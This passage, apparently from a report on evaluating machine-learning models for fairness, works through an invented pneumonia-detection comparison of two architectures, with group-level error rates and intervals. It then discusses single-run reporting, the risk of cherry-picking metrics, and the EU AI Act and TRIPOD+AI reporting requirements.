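A report on two architectures can deal with most of these problems in two tables. The following example is invented. It compares architectures X and Y at detecting pneumonia, which is more common in group B than in group A. The first table describes the test:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | Pneumonia, if at least two of three radiologists saw it |
| Test set | 10,000 people who played no part in training or selection |
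| Measures, fixed in advance | Group gap in true positive rate (main measure) and in false positive rate |
| Threshold | 0.30 for both groups and all runs, set on validation data |
| Selection rule | The settings with the highest validation AUC out of 20 tried for each architecture; group scores not used |
| Runs | 10 new seeds per architecture; no failed runs |
| Configuration | A link to the code, data split, starting weights, augmentation, optimizer, learning rate, batch size, number of passes, software versions and hardware |

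The second table gives averages over the ten runs, with 95% intervals in brackets. A positive gap means the model does worse on group B.

| Result | X | Y | X minus Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.4% | 81.3% | 0.1 |
| True positive rate, group A (800 cases) | 82.0% | 81.0% | 1.0 |
| True positive rate, group B (300 cases) | 74.0% | 77.0% | −3.0 |
| Gap in true positive rate | 8.0 (2.2 to 13.8) | 4.0 (−1.6 to 9.6) | 4.0 (−0.6 to 8.6) |
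| Its standard deviation across seeds | 2.5 | 2.0 | |
| False positive rate, group A (7,200 people without pneumonia) | 18.0% | 17.5% | 0.5 |
| False positive rate, group B (1,700 people without pneumonia) | 20.0% | 23.0% | −3.0 |
| Gap in false positive rate | 2.0 (−0.2 to 4.2) | 5.5 (3.2 to 7.8) | −3.5 (−5.4 to −1.6) |
| Its standard deviation across seeds | 1.0 | 1.0 | |

The intervals account for variation between seeds and in the choice of test people. Those in the last column compare the architectures on the same people, assuming that X and Y disagree about one person in ten.

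A hospital that looked only at accuracy might conclude that the choice of architecture doesn't matter. Y has the smaller gap in true positive rate, but the interval for the difference includes zero. The evidence is stronger that Y has the larger gap in false positives. In group B, Y finds 9 more cases of pneumonia than X but raises 51 more false alarms. A hospital might reasonably accept those if missing a case is much more harmful than a false alarm, but it needs both numbers to decide.

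Each entry in the first table also prevents one way of misleading readers. The label definition is included because a different pass mark changed which gaps were significant in the Open University data. Readers can use the selection rule to see whether the developer picked a model for its small gap, in which case the reported gap is probably too small. They can use the configuration to check whether the architectures had the same training. Here each architecture had its own best settings, so the differences may come partly from those settings.

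A hospital that buys one trained model also needs that model's own scores for each group.

*Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends a similar list for medical studies, including counts of patients and cases, the method of choosing hyperparameters, thresholds and intervals. It also advises researchers to define the subgroups before seeing any results. Its list omits repeated training runs.

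### When there is only one run

Developers of the largest models often can't afford a second training run. They can still report everything in the example except the spread across seeds, because scores by group, intervals from resampling the people in the test set, and a search for hidden groups need no further training. They should say that the results come from one run and should not attribute a gap to the architecture.

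If pretraining is too expensive to repeat, the developer can often still repeat the fine-tuning with several seeds. This shows only part of the variation, since most of the spread in gender bias among the 25 copies of BERT came from pretraining. Training several small versions of the model gives a rough idea of the rest, but the spread may change with model size.

Dang and colleagues offer a design that needs fewer runs for studies with many models. They ran most of their Eedi experiments with one seed and judged the results against the spread from a few repeat runs. All 72 runs fit on one consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory. But a spread measured on one dataset may not apply to another, since ABROCA varied much more between seeds on OULAD than on Eedi.

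### The case for a single number

A published table of group scores lets each buyer choose a model by their own rule, such as requiring a minimum score for every group. The table does not rank the models by itself, as a single number would.

Cost is a good argument against requiring many seeds for every model, but not against reporting group scores, because calculating them costs almost nothing once the developer knows who belongs to each group. However, collecting that information can be expensive or intrusive, and records are often incomplete, as they are in Eedi.

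Small groups are harder to report on because their estimates are imprecise. If a model finds 16 of 20 cases in a group, the 95% interval for its true positive rate is about 58% to 92%. Publishing "80%" for such a group could mislead readers, but including the count and the interval shows the uncertainty. Leaving the group out would suggest that nothing is wrong. The developer can also combine data from several years or hospitals, or state that the test set is too small to judge the model for that group.

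The most serious objection to reporting many measures is that it gives developers more freedom to pick a flattering one. If a developer compares two equally fair models on ten unrelated measures, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant difference at the 5% level. But a developer who publishes one number may also have picked it from ten, and readers cannot tell. Fixing the measures in advance and publishing all of them removes most of this freedom, and naming one as the main measure gives readers a clear answer to the original question.

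A single number is therefore reasonable for sorting through early candidate models that nobody is using yet. It is not enough to support a claim that one architecture is fairer than another, or a decision to use a model on people.

### What official rules and guidelines require

The European Union's AI Act will require developers of "high-risk" systems to give users instructions that state the system's accuracy, the metrics behind it and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific persons or groups. The European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the current text. High-risk systems include tools for hiring people or predicting crimes, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

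The technical documentation must be more detailed. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, it must include both overall accuracy and accuracy for the specific persons or groups on whom the system is meant to be used. Developers must also explain why their metrics suit the system, describe its architecture and main design choices, and include signed and dated test reports. Neither text requires intervals, repeated training runs or any particular measure of group gaps, so a developer could comply by reporting scores from a single run.

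The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The regulation also lets more developers and users of AI systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. Without such data, many developers could not calculate scores by group.

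The *TRIPOD+AI statement* of 2024, the main guideline for studies of prediction models in medicine, recommends that researchers evaluate performance in key subgroups. Its checklist also includes reporting whether they used any methods to address fairness.

Many studies don't meet this standard. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, a review of nine studies on breast cancer records, found that one fully reported its approach to fairness and six did not report on fairness at all. *Machine learning-based prediction model for postpartum stress urinary incontinence risk* reviewed seven studies, none of which described health inequalities between social groups. These are small samples from narrow fields, but Bissoto and colleagues cite a broader review of AI medical devices approved in the United States, in which fewer than 4% provided information on race or ethnicity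 and fewer than 19% on age groups.

Fuller reporting is feasible. *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which follows TRIPOD+AI, describes an evaluation with intervals from 1,000 resamples, counts of each type of error, and differences between demographic groups in true and false positive rates.
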